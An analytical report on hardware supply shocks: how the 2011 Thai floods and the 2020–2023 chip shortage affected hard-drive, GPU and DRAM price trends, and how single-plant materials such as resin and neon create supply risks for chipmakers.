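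The shipment forecast was far too high. Manufacturers shipped 139 million drives in the third quarter of 2012 and 136 million in the fourth, according to later IHS figures in StorageNewsletter's *HDD Market Dips in 4Q12 as PC Demand Falters* (2013). Other forecasters also overestimated third-quarter shipments. The research firm TrendFocus had expected 165 million as late as July, and Western Digital had expected 157 million. IHS blamed weak demand for PCs, which were losing buyers to phones and tablets. Damaged plants did not cause the shortfall. StorageNewsletter's *138 Million HDDs Shipped in 3Q12* reports a TrendFocus estimate that manufacturers built more than 140 million drives in the third quarter, slightly more than they could sell.

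The price forecast was much better. IHS's revenue and shipment figures imply an average price of about $62 in both quarters, still more than 20 percent above the pre-flood level. Western Digital's average price was $56 in mid-2014, compared with $46 before the flood. Prices stayed high even without the strong demand that IHS had expected to help support them.

The price per drive exaggerates how long the shortage lasted, because drives hold more each year. Between the second and third quarters of 2012, the average Western Digital drive grew from 668 to 708 gigabytes, according to StorageNewsletter's *WD* (2014). The company's average price per drive fell by about 5 percent, but its price per gigabyte fell by 10 percent.

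### How far storage fell behind its trend

Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, published its costs two years after the flood. It paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and as much as 6.4 cents during the shortage, and its cost did not return to 4.4 cents until September 2013. The price of the 3 TB Hitachi drive it normally bought rose from about $130 to $249 by November 2011. To limit its costs, Backblaze switched to other brands and bought external drives, which were cheaper than internal ones, and removed them from their cases. It also asked friends, relatives and customers to buy drives for it in shops. It estimates that these measures saved $610,000 over the two years.

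Storage was therefore two years behind its trend in September 2013, whatever the trend was. To follow the lag after that, one has to choose a rate of decline. Backblaze gives the cost of a gigabyte in 1981 as more than $1 million. Going from there to 4.4 cents in 30 years gives

r = ln(1,000,000/0.044)/30 ≈ 0.565,

or a fall of about 43 percent a year. This is close to the average of 0.58 that Farmer and Lafond found for hard drives. But Backblaze's own costs had fallen more slowly just before the flood. In Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, which covers its purchases up to November 2022, the series starts at 11.4 cents in January 2009. The cost therefore fell by 30 percent a year until September 2011. The table measures the lag against both rates, starting from September 2011.

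| Date | Backblaze's cost per gigabyte | Average yearly fall since the previous date | Lag behind the 30-year trend | Lag behind the 2009–2011 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 4.4¢ | 30% | none | none |
| September 2013 | 4.4¢ | 0% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| End of 2017 | 3.3¢ | 6.5% | 5.7 years | 5.4 years |
| November 2022 | 1.44¢ | 16% | 9.2 years | 8.0 years |

(Backblaze describes the decline after 2017 as just over 9 percent a year, but it seems to have divided the total fall of 56 percent by the number of years. The compound rate is higher.)

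The lag kept growing for at least nine years after the shortage ended, so in the terms used here this was a slowdown and not just a delay. The conclusion holds even against a slow trend. Backblaze estimated that its purchases during the shortage would have cost $1.78 million if prices had kept falling at or near "the historical rate". It bought about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), so the estimate assumes an average price of 3.6 cents per gigabyte. If it bought at a steady pace, the assumed decline was only about 20 percent a year. Even at that rate, prices would have reached their November 2022 level six years earlier.

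The 30-year trend could hardly have continued anyway. By November 2022, it would have cut the price of a 16 TB drive to about $1.30, less than the cost of the motor. To keep to the trend while still charging about $230 per drive, manufacturers would have needed to fit nearly 3,000 TB into each one.

### Lost capacity and long-term contracts

Lost capacity explains the price jump of late 2011 and probably most of the high prices in the first half of 2012, but not much after that. Industry shipments had not returned to 176 million drives a quarter by mid-2014, and according to Huxiu they never have. Huxiu also estimates that manufacturers used about 90 percent of their capacity before the flood but only 77 to 81 percent afterward. Yet Backblaze's cost stayed above its pre-flood level for about a year after the industry had spare capacity again.

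Contracts signed during the shortage may account for part of that year. In the second quarter of 2012, many PC makers worried about running out of drives and signed long-term agreements that guaranteed deliveries at about 20 percent above pre-flood prices, according to IHS. Twenty percent above the pre-flood average of $51 is $61, almost exactly the industry's average price in late 2012. This is consistent with contracts keeping prices up, but buyers may have accepted these terms because they expected the market price to stay about that high regardless.

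Contracts only postpone a fall in price. A PC maker with a 2012 agreement could negotiate a lower price when it expired, unless suppliers had some other reason to keep prices high. Contracts could therefore explain high prices through 2012 and perhaps 2013, but not the slow decline up to 2017.

### Did the mergers keep prices high?

Two large mergers were already under way when the flood came. Western Digital had announced its purchase of Hitachi's drive business in March 2011, and Seagate had announced its purchase of Samsung's in April. The European and US authorities required Western Digital to sell some of Hitachi's production lines for desktop drives, which went to Toshiba. The mergers reduced the number of drive makers from five to three, and the combined share of the two largest rose from 62 percent in the third quarter of 2011 to 85 percent in early 2012. IHS expected prices to stay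 high mainly because of this consolidation.

Western Digital's accounts offer some support for this view. Its average price per drive rose by $10 between the quarter before the flood and mid-2014, and about two-thirds of the increase was extra gross profit. But by then the company had absorbed Hitachi's hard-drive business, which sold a different range of drives, so the two averages are not fully comparable.

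Western Digital's operating margins after the flood look high mainly in comparison with a poor year. According to Huxiu, margins at Seagate and Western Digital were about 6 to 7 percent before the flood and settled at 11 to 16 percent after the shortage, which suggests that pricing power nearly doubled their profitability. However, Western Digital reported an operating margin of 8 percent in the year to mid-2011 and 15.5 percent the year before. If the mergers helped, they may have done so by making good years more common.

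Drive prices did not collapse after 2012, even though demand was weak and plants stood partly idle. Memory makers usually keep their fabs running when demand is weak, but drive makers have less reason to keep producing. Each drive needs its own motor, heads, disks and case, so a company that cuts production also avoids most of the cost. In the quarter before the flood, Western Digital's depreciation and amortization equaled only about 7 percent of its production costs. A glut of drives would therefore probably have been milder than a glut of memory even with five competitors, and having only three made it more likely that when one held back production, its rivals would too.

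### Slower gains in areal density

Manufacturers can lower the cost per gigabyte most effectively by increasing areal density, the number of bits stored per unit of disk surface, because the drive then holds more data with the same parts. Adding disks also raises capacity, but each disk needs two more heads, and adding an eleventh disk to a ten-disk drive raises its capacity by only 10 percent.

Backblaze's purchases allow a rough test of how much this mattered. Its cost per gigabyte can be split into the capacity of the drives it mainly bought and the price of each drive. It started with 1 TB drives, had moved to 3 TB by September 2011, and was buying 16 TB drives in November 2022. The yearly changes below assume that it was still buying 1 TB drives in January 2009.

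| | January 2009 – September 2011 | September 2011 – November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per drive | +51% | +16% |
| Price per drive | +6% | +5% |
| Cost per gigabyte | −30% | −10% |

The price of a drive rose at about the same rate in both periods. Nearly all of the slowdown came from capacity, which grew much more slowly after 2011. Areal density must have grown more slowly still, because manufacturers also raised capacity by adding disks, which they could pack more tightly by filling drives with helium to reduce drag. This is the best evidence that something other than high prices per drive slowed progress in storage after the shortage.

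The main reason is that as magnetic spots get smaller, heat can flip their magnetization. Manufacturers can use a material that holds its magnetization more firmly, but an ordinary head can't write to it. Seagate's solution is to heat each spot with a laser as the head writes. The company planned to sell such drives between 2018 and 2020, but technical problems delayed them until 2024–2025.

The slowdown seems to have begun before the flood. The 30 percent annual decline in 2009–2011 was already slower than the 30-year average of 43 percent, although two and a half years of one company's purchases are weak evidence. In the quarter before the flood, Western Digital reported that price declines were minimal and smaller than normal for the season. It was passing on part of the higher cost of rare-earth metals, so that quarter's prices are weak evidence about density. The flood may therefore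 have hidden a change already under way. Anyone looking at a price chart would naturally date the break to October 2011, which is the kind of mistake Zivot and Andrews warned about.

### Did the mergers slow innovation?

The mergers may be partly responsible for the slow growth in capacity, since a drive maker with fewer rivals has less to lose by delaying larger drives. But the mergers could also have sped up that growth by letting companies combine patents and avoid duplicating research.

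In *Mergers and Innovation*, Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the mergers' overall effect. They collected data on research spending, patents, and the 1,931 hard-drive models and 1,353 solid-state models that Amazon sold between 2001 and 2016. They compared changes at the hard-drive makers with changes at makers of solid-state drives and other flash storage, which the mergers did not directly involve. The difference between these changes is an estimate of the mergers' effect if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

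Seagate increased its research spending relative to revenue and brought out more models, and its research became more effective at lowering the cost per gigabyte. Western Digital also spent more on research, but its spending became less effective by that measure, possibly because China approved its merger only on the condition that it keep Hitachi's business separate, so it had to run two sets of factories and sales teams. The results for Toshiba were too unreliable to interpret. Bennato, Davies and colleagues also found large differences between the companies in the published version (2021).

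These results count against the idea that consolidation simply stopped innovation, but they don't show whether it slowed the fall in prices. The mergers took effect during the flood, which affected all the hard-drive makers and spared the comparison group, so the method has trouble separating the effects of the mergers from those of the flood. The price data also all come from May 2017, so a model launched in 2012 enters the comparison at its 2017 price, not at the price buyers paid during the shortage. Bennato and colleagues don't claim that the mergers caused the changes, though they think the case for a causal effect is reasonably good for Seagate.

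Another approach is to model how companies decide whether to merge, invest or leave the industry, and then simulate different merger rules. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, did this with hard-drive data from 1996 to 2016. They found that innovation increases as competitors are added to a monopoly, but levels off beyond a few firms. In the 2020 version, the usual practice of blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain is about right, which would have allowed the industry to go from five firms to three. An earlier draft, Igami and Uetake (2016), put the threshold at five or fewer, and Bennato and colleagues cite a 2017 draft that put it at six. By either of those standards, regulators should have blocked the mergers. The answer evidently depends on details of the model, so it is weak support for either side.

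The evidence suggests that different causes mattered at different times. Damaged plants drove prices up until about mid-2012. Contracts and the stronger position of the remaining manufacturers then probably kept prices high for another year or so. After that, slow growth in capacity per drive explains most of the lag, and the flood can't have caused much of it.

### Did the shortage speed up the move to solid-state drives?

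Solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash memory chips, are much faster than hard drives but cost more per gigabyte. Huxiu argues that high hard-drive prices after the flood weakened PC sales and encouraged buyers to switch to SSDs, which would help explain why hard-drive shipments never recovered.

Prices in 2012 make it unlikely that the shortage moved many buyers from hard drives to SSDs. SSDs cost roughly a dollar per gigabyte that year, about 18 times the retail price of hard drives before the flood and about ten times the price at the peak of the shortage. Huxiu estimates that buyers of bulk storage start to switch when the ratio falls to two or three.

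The ratio matters less to someone who needs little storage. A laptop buyer could buy a 128-gigabyte SSD for about $128, while the average price of a hard drive rose from $51 to $66. The flood thus reduced the extra cost of an SSD by a fifth, from about $77 to $62. That might have persuaded some undecided buyers.

Shipment figures do not show a rush to SSDs when hard drives were scarcest. Manufacturers shipped 5.7 million SSDs in the first quarter of 2012 and 7.1 million in the second, according to IHS data from StorageNewsletter. By comparison, Western Digital had estimated that buyers wanted about 170 million hard drives in the last quarter of 2011, some 50 million more than the industry delivered. SSD shipments grew faster in the third quarter of 2012, to 10.5 million, when hard drives were easier to get and their prices were falling. PC makers need time to redesign their products, so some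 of this growth could be a delayed response to the floods.

Flash storage took buyers away from hard drives largely because people bought phones and tablets, which had used flash from the beginning, instead of new PCs. Robertson had already described this as a problem for PC makers in October 2011, before the shortage could have had much effect.

### Hard-drive prices in 2026

In 2022 Backblaze predicted that drives would cost a cent per gigabyte by mid-2025, but hard-drive prices have since risen sharply, mainly because AI data centers need so much storage. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* compared retail prices in January 2026 with those in September 2025. By June 2026, hard-drive contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, according to a Nikkei report that TechNews summarizes in *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026). *The Rise In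 Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that hard drives and SSDs had both doubled in price.

In *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, Kretzschmar (2026) lists what he has paid for hard drives since 2018. His cost per gigabyte fell from 1.8 cents in 2018 to 1.25 cents in 2024, when he bought a 20 TB external drive for $249.99. In November 2026, the same store was selling the same drive for $549.99, or 2.75 cents per gigabyte, which is more than he paid in 2018.

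The 2024 and 2026 figures are sale prices for a single external drive, so they don't continue Backblaze's series exactly, but the choice of price makes little difference to the lag. At 2.75 cents, storage is about 14 years behind the 30-year trend. If a bulk buyer still paid Backblaze's 2022 price, the lag would be 13 years, because the trend price has fallen for four more years since then.

Prices have risen much less for large customers. According to Huxiu, the industry's average price per gigabyte rose by 14 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Seagate's price per terabyte rose by only about 1 percent in its last financial year, while its cost per terabyte fell by about 15 percent, so its gross margin grew from 35 to 46 percent. Drives are still getting cheaper to make, in part because Seagate's laser-assisted drives have finally arrived, but buyers are not getting the benefit.

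Seagate and Western Digital are relying on higher storage capacity per drive to increase supply, rather than expanding production to build more drives. A shortage of heads and disks would limit production in any case, because both companies sized their own parts factories for the shrinking market of the previous decade. SSDs offer little relief, since flash memory has also become more expensive. In 2026, SSDs cost about 20 times as much per gigabyte as hard drives, roughly the same ratio as before the flood.

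## The chip shortage of 2020–2023

During the chip shortage that began in late 2020, chipmakers sold more than ever, whereas the Thai floods had cut hard-drive output by more than a third. Linley Gwennap of TechInsights noted in December 2021 that worldwide chip sales had passed $144 billion in the latest quarter, a record and 31 percent more than before the pandemic. Demand had grown even faster. Because of the shortage, carmakers built about 13 million fewer vehicles. The shortage's effect on the price of computing is harder to measure because cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards at the same time.

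### From canceled orders to a shortage

Carmakers closed plants in the spring of 2020 and canceled chip orders because they expected a long slump. Car sales fell 14 percent that year, but they began to recover within months. Meanwhile, people who worked and studied at home bought laptops, monitors and game consoles. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, sold the canceled capacity to the makers of these products. When carmakers tried to restore their orders in late 2020, the foundries were full. Even with spare capacity, a foundry needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips.

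Several disruptions then reduced supply. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas cut power to Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Austin. On March 19 a fire damaged a fab in Naka, Japan, where Renesas made microcontrollers, the small chips that control a car's brakes, windows and engine. Renesas restarted production within a month but took about three months to regain full capacity. COVID outbreaks closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia that summer. These disruptions worsened a shortage that had already forced several carmakers to cut production in January.

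### The Commerce Department survey

In September 2021 the US government asked chipmakers and their customers to describe their supply problems. More than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major chipmaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. Their median stock of the chips hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' worth to less than five. With so little in reserve, a US factory might have to stop if a chip plant overseas closed for two or three weeks.

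The inventory figure comes from only 25 chip users, according to Knight in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*, and it is of little use for judging the supply of chips that were easier to buy. The department also reported that fabs had run at over 90 percent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, but it took that figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which was lobbying for subsidies. The department used the results to argue for $52 billion in support for US chipmaking. Leopold (2022), in *How to Interpret Chip Supply Chain Data*, objected that the data mostly confirmed that supply chains were in trouble, not that Congress urgently needed to pass the funding bill.

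Buyers had the most trouble finding chips made with older manufacturing processes. Chipmakers name processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The most advanced chips of 2021 used a 5-nanometer process. The scarce microcontrollers used 40- to 250-nanometer processes, and the scarce analog chips, which handle tasks such as power management, used 40- to 800-nanometer processes.

Chips made with old processes earn too little to pay for new fabs. Suppose a wafer made with an old process sells for $2,000 and costs $1,000 in materials, labor and energy. A fab that paid off its equipment years ago makes $1,000 on each wafer. A new fab that cost $3 billion and produces 40,000 wafers a month must also recover $1,250 per wafer to pay for itself in five years, so it loses $250 on each one. Prices rise in a shortage, but the new fab may not open until the shortage is over.

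The Semiconductor Industry Association expected chipmakers to spend almost $150 billion on plant and equipment in 2021, up from a previous record of $115 billion. The three largest chipmakers alone had announced more than $60 billion, according to Deloitte. But S&P Global Mobility, a market researcher for the car industry, noted in 2023 that most investment in new capacity goes to advanced processes. Many analog and power chips gain little from these processes and will always need the older ones.

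### Order inflation and lead times

Buyers made the shortage look worse by ordering more chips than they needed. Small changes in what consumers buy often cause large swings in orders further up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. EMSNow's *Smacked by the Bullwhip Again* lists four causes that the researcher Hau Lee identified at Hewlett-Packard. Companies treat a jump in orders as a jump in demand, place orders in large batches, buy early when they expect prices to rise, and exaggerate their needs when a supplier is rationing. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a customer who needs 100 chips will order 200, so the supplier's orders double even though nobody is using more chips.

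Restocking has a similar effect, even when companies don't exaggerate their needs. A company rebuilding its stock from five days' supply to 40 within a 90-day quarter must order 39 percent more than it uses. The extra orders stop once the stock is rebuilt.

Lead time, the wait between ordering a chip and receiving it, is the most common measure of the shortage. The next table gives average lead times from the brokerage Susquehanna, as reported by Bloomberg (2021), Bloomberg's *Chip Crisis in 'Danger Zone' as Wait Times Reach New Record* (2021), Digital Trends, SemiMedia's *SFG* (2021) and two later SemiMedia articles, both titled *Bloomberg* (2022).

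| Period | Average lead time |
|---|---|
| Normal | 12–15 weeks |
| First quarter of 2021 | 16 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2021 (April) | 17 weeks |
| Third quarter of 2021 | over 20 weeks |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 (November) | 22.3 weeks |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 (December, new method) | 25.8 weeks |
| First quarter of 2022 (February) | 26.2 weeks |

Susquehanna added new data sources in December 2021 and revised its earlier estimates. The revised data show that lead times grew by only six days that month, so most of the apparent jump from November is due to the change of method. SemiMedia reported that microcontroller lead times were 35.7 weeks in February 2022. Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner* (2023), which uses a different dataset, gives an average lead time of 36 weeks in January 2022 and 27 weeks a year later, still almost three times the pre-pandemic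 level.

Susquehanna's analyst Chris Rolland warned in April 2021 that the industry might be shipping more chips than customers needed. Lead times had last peaked in 2018, just before a year of falling sales. By February 2022, Sheffi (2022) was warning in *'Phantom orders', the global chip shortage and the next big recession* about what would happen when customers canceled. Seifert and Isaksson (2022) also described widespread double-ordering. None of them measured how many orders were unnecessary. The glut that followed fits their account, but weaker demand for PCs and phones could have caused much of it anyway.

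S&P Global Mobility estimated lost car production by comparing carmakers' announcements with earlier production plans. By this measure, the chip shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, including 3.5 million in the third quarter, then by 3 million in 2022 and 524,000 in the first half of 2023. Autocar's *Vehicle production unlikely to rebound in 2023* gives slightly higher figures for the first two years. Losses fell partly because carmakers learned to plan around a limited supply. They also used their chips in their most profitable models and offered fewer discounts, so some earned more while selling fewer cars.

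### Graphics cards at list and street prices

Nvidia launched its RTX 30 series of graphics cards in September 2020, and they sold out immediately. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, collected daily prices for unused cards on the resale site StockX from June to the beginning of September 2021. The last column below converts each markup into years of lost progress, assuming that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, Epoch AI's central estimate for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021.

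| Card | List price at launch | Average resale price | Years behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | 1.6 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 3.1 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 2.9 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 3.4 |

The cheapest card had the largest markup, so the shortage hurt buyers with small budgets most. The markups did not affect buyers who managed to find a card at list price.

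Retail prices followed a similar path. 3DCenter, a German hardware site, regularly compared them with list prices. The figures below come from reports on its survey in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany*, HWCooling's *GPUs finally getting cheaper, Radeon prices are lowest in a year*, Mujtaba (2022) and HotHardware's *Radeon Graphics Card Prices Plunge Below MSRP Amid Crypto Crash*. AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in graphics cards.

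| Date | Nvidia, compared with list price | AMD, compared with list price |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | +204% | +114% |
| August 2021 | +50% | +53% |
| February 2022 | +57% | +45% |
| April 2022 | +19% | +12% |
| Mid-2022 | +2% | −8% |

HotHardware gives a slightly higher peak for Nvidia cards, 218 percent above list price. Some cards had markups far above the average. In May 2021, the RTX 3080 cost €2,999 in Germany, more than four times its list price of €719, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 Series Pricing Reaches 3x MSRP in Europe* (2021).

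### Shortage or cryptocurrency mining?

Until September 2022, people could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning it by running calculations that graphics cards do well. Ethereum's price rose sharply in 2021, which made each card more profitable. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found that second-hand card prices closely tracked Ethereum's price.

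Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought roughly 700,000 of the graphics cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or about a quarter of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021*. The firm assumed that miners had bought any cards beyond the number PC buyers normally take. This method would also attribute a surge in gaming purchases during lockdowns to mining, and the firm admitted that the parts shortage had made its model less precise.

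Wilson used price data to test whether miners influenced the price of graphics cards. A miner cares only about how much Ethereum a card can earn, so if miners set a card's price, it should rise and fall with the price of Ethereum. Miners should prefer the cards with the lowest price per unit of mining speed, which were the RTX 3080 and the 3060 Ti. When the price of Ethereum rose by 1 percent in a day, the prices of these two cards rose by about 0.2 percent on average. The prices of the other two cards showed no significant link to Ethereum's.

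This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In Wilson's model, a 1 percent rise in Ethereum's price should raise the price of a miner's card by the full 1 percent. Ethereum explained less than 8 percent of the daily variation in any card's price. The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the 3080 followed Ethereum more closely than the 3090 did. Resale prices may have taken more than a day to adjust. The RTX 3070, which did not follow Ethereum, still sold for more than twice its list price, so mining may not explain the whole markup.

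Higher production costs explain only a little of the rise in graphics card prices. Jon Peddie Research found that the prices of some components had risen by up to 70 percent. But the card maker Zotac raised the price of its RTX 3080 by 12 percent between December 2020 and January 2021, from $750 to $840, according to TechPowerUp.

The fall in GPU prices in 2022 is the clearest evidence that mining had helped raise them. In February, German shops still charged about 50 percent more than list price. By the middle of the year the markup had almost disappeared, although chips in general were still scarce. Mining Ethereum by then earned less than a tenth of what it had in May 2021, and miners were selling their used cards. Fortune (2022) reported that GPU prices fell by an average of 15 percent in May 2022. Buyers were also waiting for new models, so mining was probably not the only reason for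 the drop.

Card prices probably would not have risen so high without both the chip shortage and mining. Manufacturers could not make enough cards to satisfy the miners, who competed with gamers for the available supply. Mining probably accounts for most of the extreme markup of May 2021, when the average chip lead time was only a few weeks longer than normal.

For the next generation of cards, the measured trend depends heavily on which prices are compared. The RTX 4080 came out in November 2022 at $1,199, and Digital Trends reported that shops still had it in stock at that price almost two months later. By Nvidia's specifications, its peak performance in 32-bit arithmetic, the measure used in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), is about 64 percent higher than the RTX 3080's. At list prices, it offered 5 percent less performance per dollar than the RTX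 3080, whereas the usual trend would have brought an improvement of about 80 percent between the two releases. It offered 127 percent more performance per dollar than an RTX 3080 at the price buyers paid on StockX in the summer of 2021.

Performance per dollar stalled between these two cards at list prices but rose very fast at street prices, mainly because street prices started from a peak. The result also depends on which cards are compared. At list prices, the top model, the RTX 4090, offered more than twice the performance per dollar of the RTX 3090. Nvidia may have raised the price of the 4080 after seeing what people would pay during the shortage, but it had also moved to a more expensive manufacturing process.

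### Leading-edge chips and AI accelerators

The shortage affected the newest manufacturing processes less than the older ones. In 2021 TSMC, the largest foundry, told customers it would charge roughly 10 percent more for its most advanced chips and up to 20 percent more for older types. It began large-scale production on its 5-nanometer process in 2020 and on the next one, 3-nanometer, at the end of 2022. The interval between them was about half a year longer than the previous one. The delay may have had little to do with the shortage, since each new process is harder to develop than the last.

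For accelerators, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data on Nvidia's data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025. The performance of each year's best model in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI grew by 68.7 percent a year, while its release price grew by 22.7 percent. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 37 percent a year and doubled every 2.2 years. Memory capacity per dollar grew by only 5.8 percent a year. But the paper fits a single growth rate to the whole period, which would hide a pause of two or three years.

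Epoch AI's data on what companies paid suggest a pause in the growth of GPU performance per dollar. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and its successor, the H100, reached customers around the end of 2022. In the first quarter of 2023, the H100 offered only about 27 percent more performance per dollar than the A100. Had performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, the rate Epoch AI had estimated for GPUs used in machine learning, the H100 would have offered more than twice as much as the A100.

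The chip shortage was probably not the main reason for the pause in performance per dollar around the H100. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, when ChatGPT's success had set off a rush for accelerators and Nvidia could charge far more than its costs. The average performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. It grew by an average of 49 percent a year over the three years to the end of 2025, faster than the older trend, so the pause was not the start of a lasting slowdown.

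### The glut of 2022–2023

Memory went through a milder boom and a much deeper bust than graphics cards. The contract price of a common type of DRAM, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs, rose 44 percent from $2.85 at the end of 2020 to $4.10 in the third quarter of 2021, according to TrendForce. The 2021 price was half the $8.19 peak of the previous boom, in September 2018.

Demand for PCs and phones weakened in 2022, just as many electronics companies found they had more chips than they needed. They used up their stocks before ordering more, so DRAM makers' sales fell further than the decline in PCs and phones alone would have caused. By September 2023 the same DRAM chip cost $1.30, less than a third of its 2021 price. Car chips followed a different cycle. Microcontrollers still had long lead times in early 2023, when memory makers could not sell all they produced.

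Among the memory makers, SK Hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won, and Micron had a net loss of $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year. SK Hynix planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Micron reduced its investment from about $12 billion to $7 billion. Samsung kept investing at about the same rate but cut production from April 2023. These cuts ended the glut and later contributed to the memory shortage of 2025–2026.

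The price of the DDR4 chip fell by about 21 percent a year between its 2018 and 2021 peaks, and by about 19 percent a year between its low of $2.81 at the end of 2019 and its low in 2023. Both rates are somewhat faster than the 15 percent a year that AI Impacts found for DRAM since 2010. These figures cover only one aging chip, but they show no sign that the shortage slowed the decline in memory prices.

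### Quality-adjusted chip prices after the shortage

A quality-adjusted price index tries to measure what buyers pay for the same performance, so it should fall when a better chip sells at the old price. The broadest official series, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing* (2026), covers chips and other electronic components made in the United States. It fell by about 1.4 percent a year before the shortage and by 1.7 percent in 2021, then rose by 3.5 percent in 2022, 0.3 percent in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024. Taken literally, these figures would mean a lasting change, because the index was still rising after the shortage ended.

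The index is an imperfect measure of chip prices because it includes parts such as circuit boards and connectors and is not adjusted for general inflation, which reached 8 percent in 2022. Official statistics have also missed large improvements in chips before. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that the price of microprocessors of constant quality fell by 43 percent a year between 2008 and 2013, while the official index fell by only 8 percent a year. Atalay (2025) also argues that official price indexes understate quality improvements in computer-related industries. An error that large could easily hide the shortage's effect on prices, or show an effect when there was none.

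Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish (2024), in *Transistors All the Way Down*, tried to avoid the problem by calculating a price per transistor. They estimated each fab's transistor output from its capacity, rate of use and installed technology, then divided chip sales by that output. In their preliminary results, the fall in microprocessor prices has slowed in recent years, but prices of other logic chips, including GPUs and AI processors, have fallen faster than those of microprocessors. They attribute the progress in GPUs to demand from cryptocurrency and AI, which also made GPUs scarce. They did not test whether the shortage changed the trend, and neither Atalay nor Del Sozzo and colleagues isolated its effect, so there is no good estimate of a lasting effect on quality-adjusted chip prices. The official index alone is too unreliable to establish one.

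## Neon, helium and other materials made in a few plants

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped production of about half the neon that chipmakers use, while carmakers were still short of chips. Neon is one of several materials that cost very little per chip but come from a handful of plants, so a single accident or war can remove much of the world's supply. This has happened several times since 1993. The price of the material usually rose several-fold and chip buyers panicked, but there is little sign that chipmakers lost much output.

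### The resin plant explosion of 1993

On July 4, 1993, an explosion and fire shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, and killed one person. The plant made the epoxy resin for the plastic housings of chips. According to an accident report, *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum*, gas leaked from a drum used to recover a solvent, the leak worsened as workers removed some of the fluid, and the gas exploded.

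Tech Monitor reported in August that the explosion had cut off 60 percent of the world's production of a resin that Sumitomo believed was in about 80 percent of all chips. By those figures, roughly half of the world's chips depended on one plant.

Memory prices rose within days. In July Tech Monitor reported that spot prices had risen by at least 30 percent and in some cases doubled. Five distributors quoted $65 to $72 for a 1-megabyte memory module that had cost $33 about a week earlier. Chipmakers still had resin, so the increase came from fear of a shortage. Large computer makers had plenty of memory in stock, and the panic mainly hurt small firms that built a few dozen machines a day. At the long-run rate of decline in DRAM prices, a buyer who paid double was paying what the trend price had been about a year and a half earlier.

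The fear was reasonable because in August most companies had enough resin for one or two months, and restarting the plant was expected to take at least six. If other producers kept making the remaining 40 percent, a one-month stock would run out in late September and a two-month stock would last a little over three months, until about November. Sumitomo restarted production by the end of November, less than five months after the explosion, and the Semiconductor Industry Association announced that this would prevent the shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Companies with small stocks must have found resin elsewhere or used less of it in the meantime.

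It is hard to tell how long the explosion affected memory prices, because the spread of Windows was causing a shortage at about the same time.

### Why Ukraine purified so much neon

Chipmakers draw circuits by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a step called lithography. For most layers, the light comes from an excimer laser. An electric discharge makes argon or krypton atoms bind briefly with fluorine, and the resulting molecules give off ultraviolet light as they fall apart. Neon makes up more than 95 percent of the gas in the laser. It helps to transfer energy to the other gases but doesn't react with them. The fluorine slowly reacts with the laser's own parts, however, and impurities build up, so operators have to keep replacing the mixture. (The newest lithography machines make their light in another way and need no neon, but even the most advanced chips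 use excimer lasers for many layers.)

Air contains only about 18 parts per million of neon, so a producer must process about 55,000 cubic meters of air to get one cubic meter of neon. Nobody would do this for the neon alone, but steelworks already liquefy huge amounts of air to get oxygen. Neon remains a gas at that temperature, so the plant can collect it as a crude mixture at little extra cost. Another company then purifies it to the 99.999 percent that lasers require.

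According to R&D World, the cost of building an air separation plant grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its capacity, so a plant eight times as large costs only about four times as much, or half as much per unit of gas. Ukraine's steelworks had very large plants of this kind, and two companies that purified the crude gas, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, came to dominate the market.

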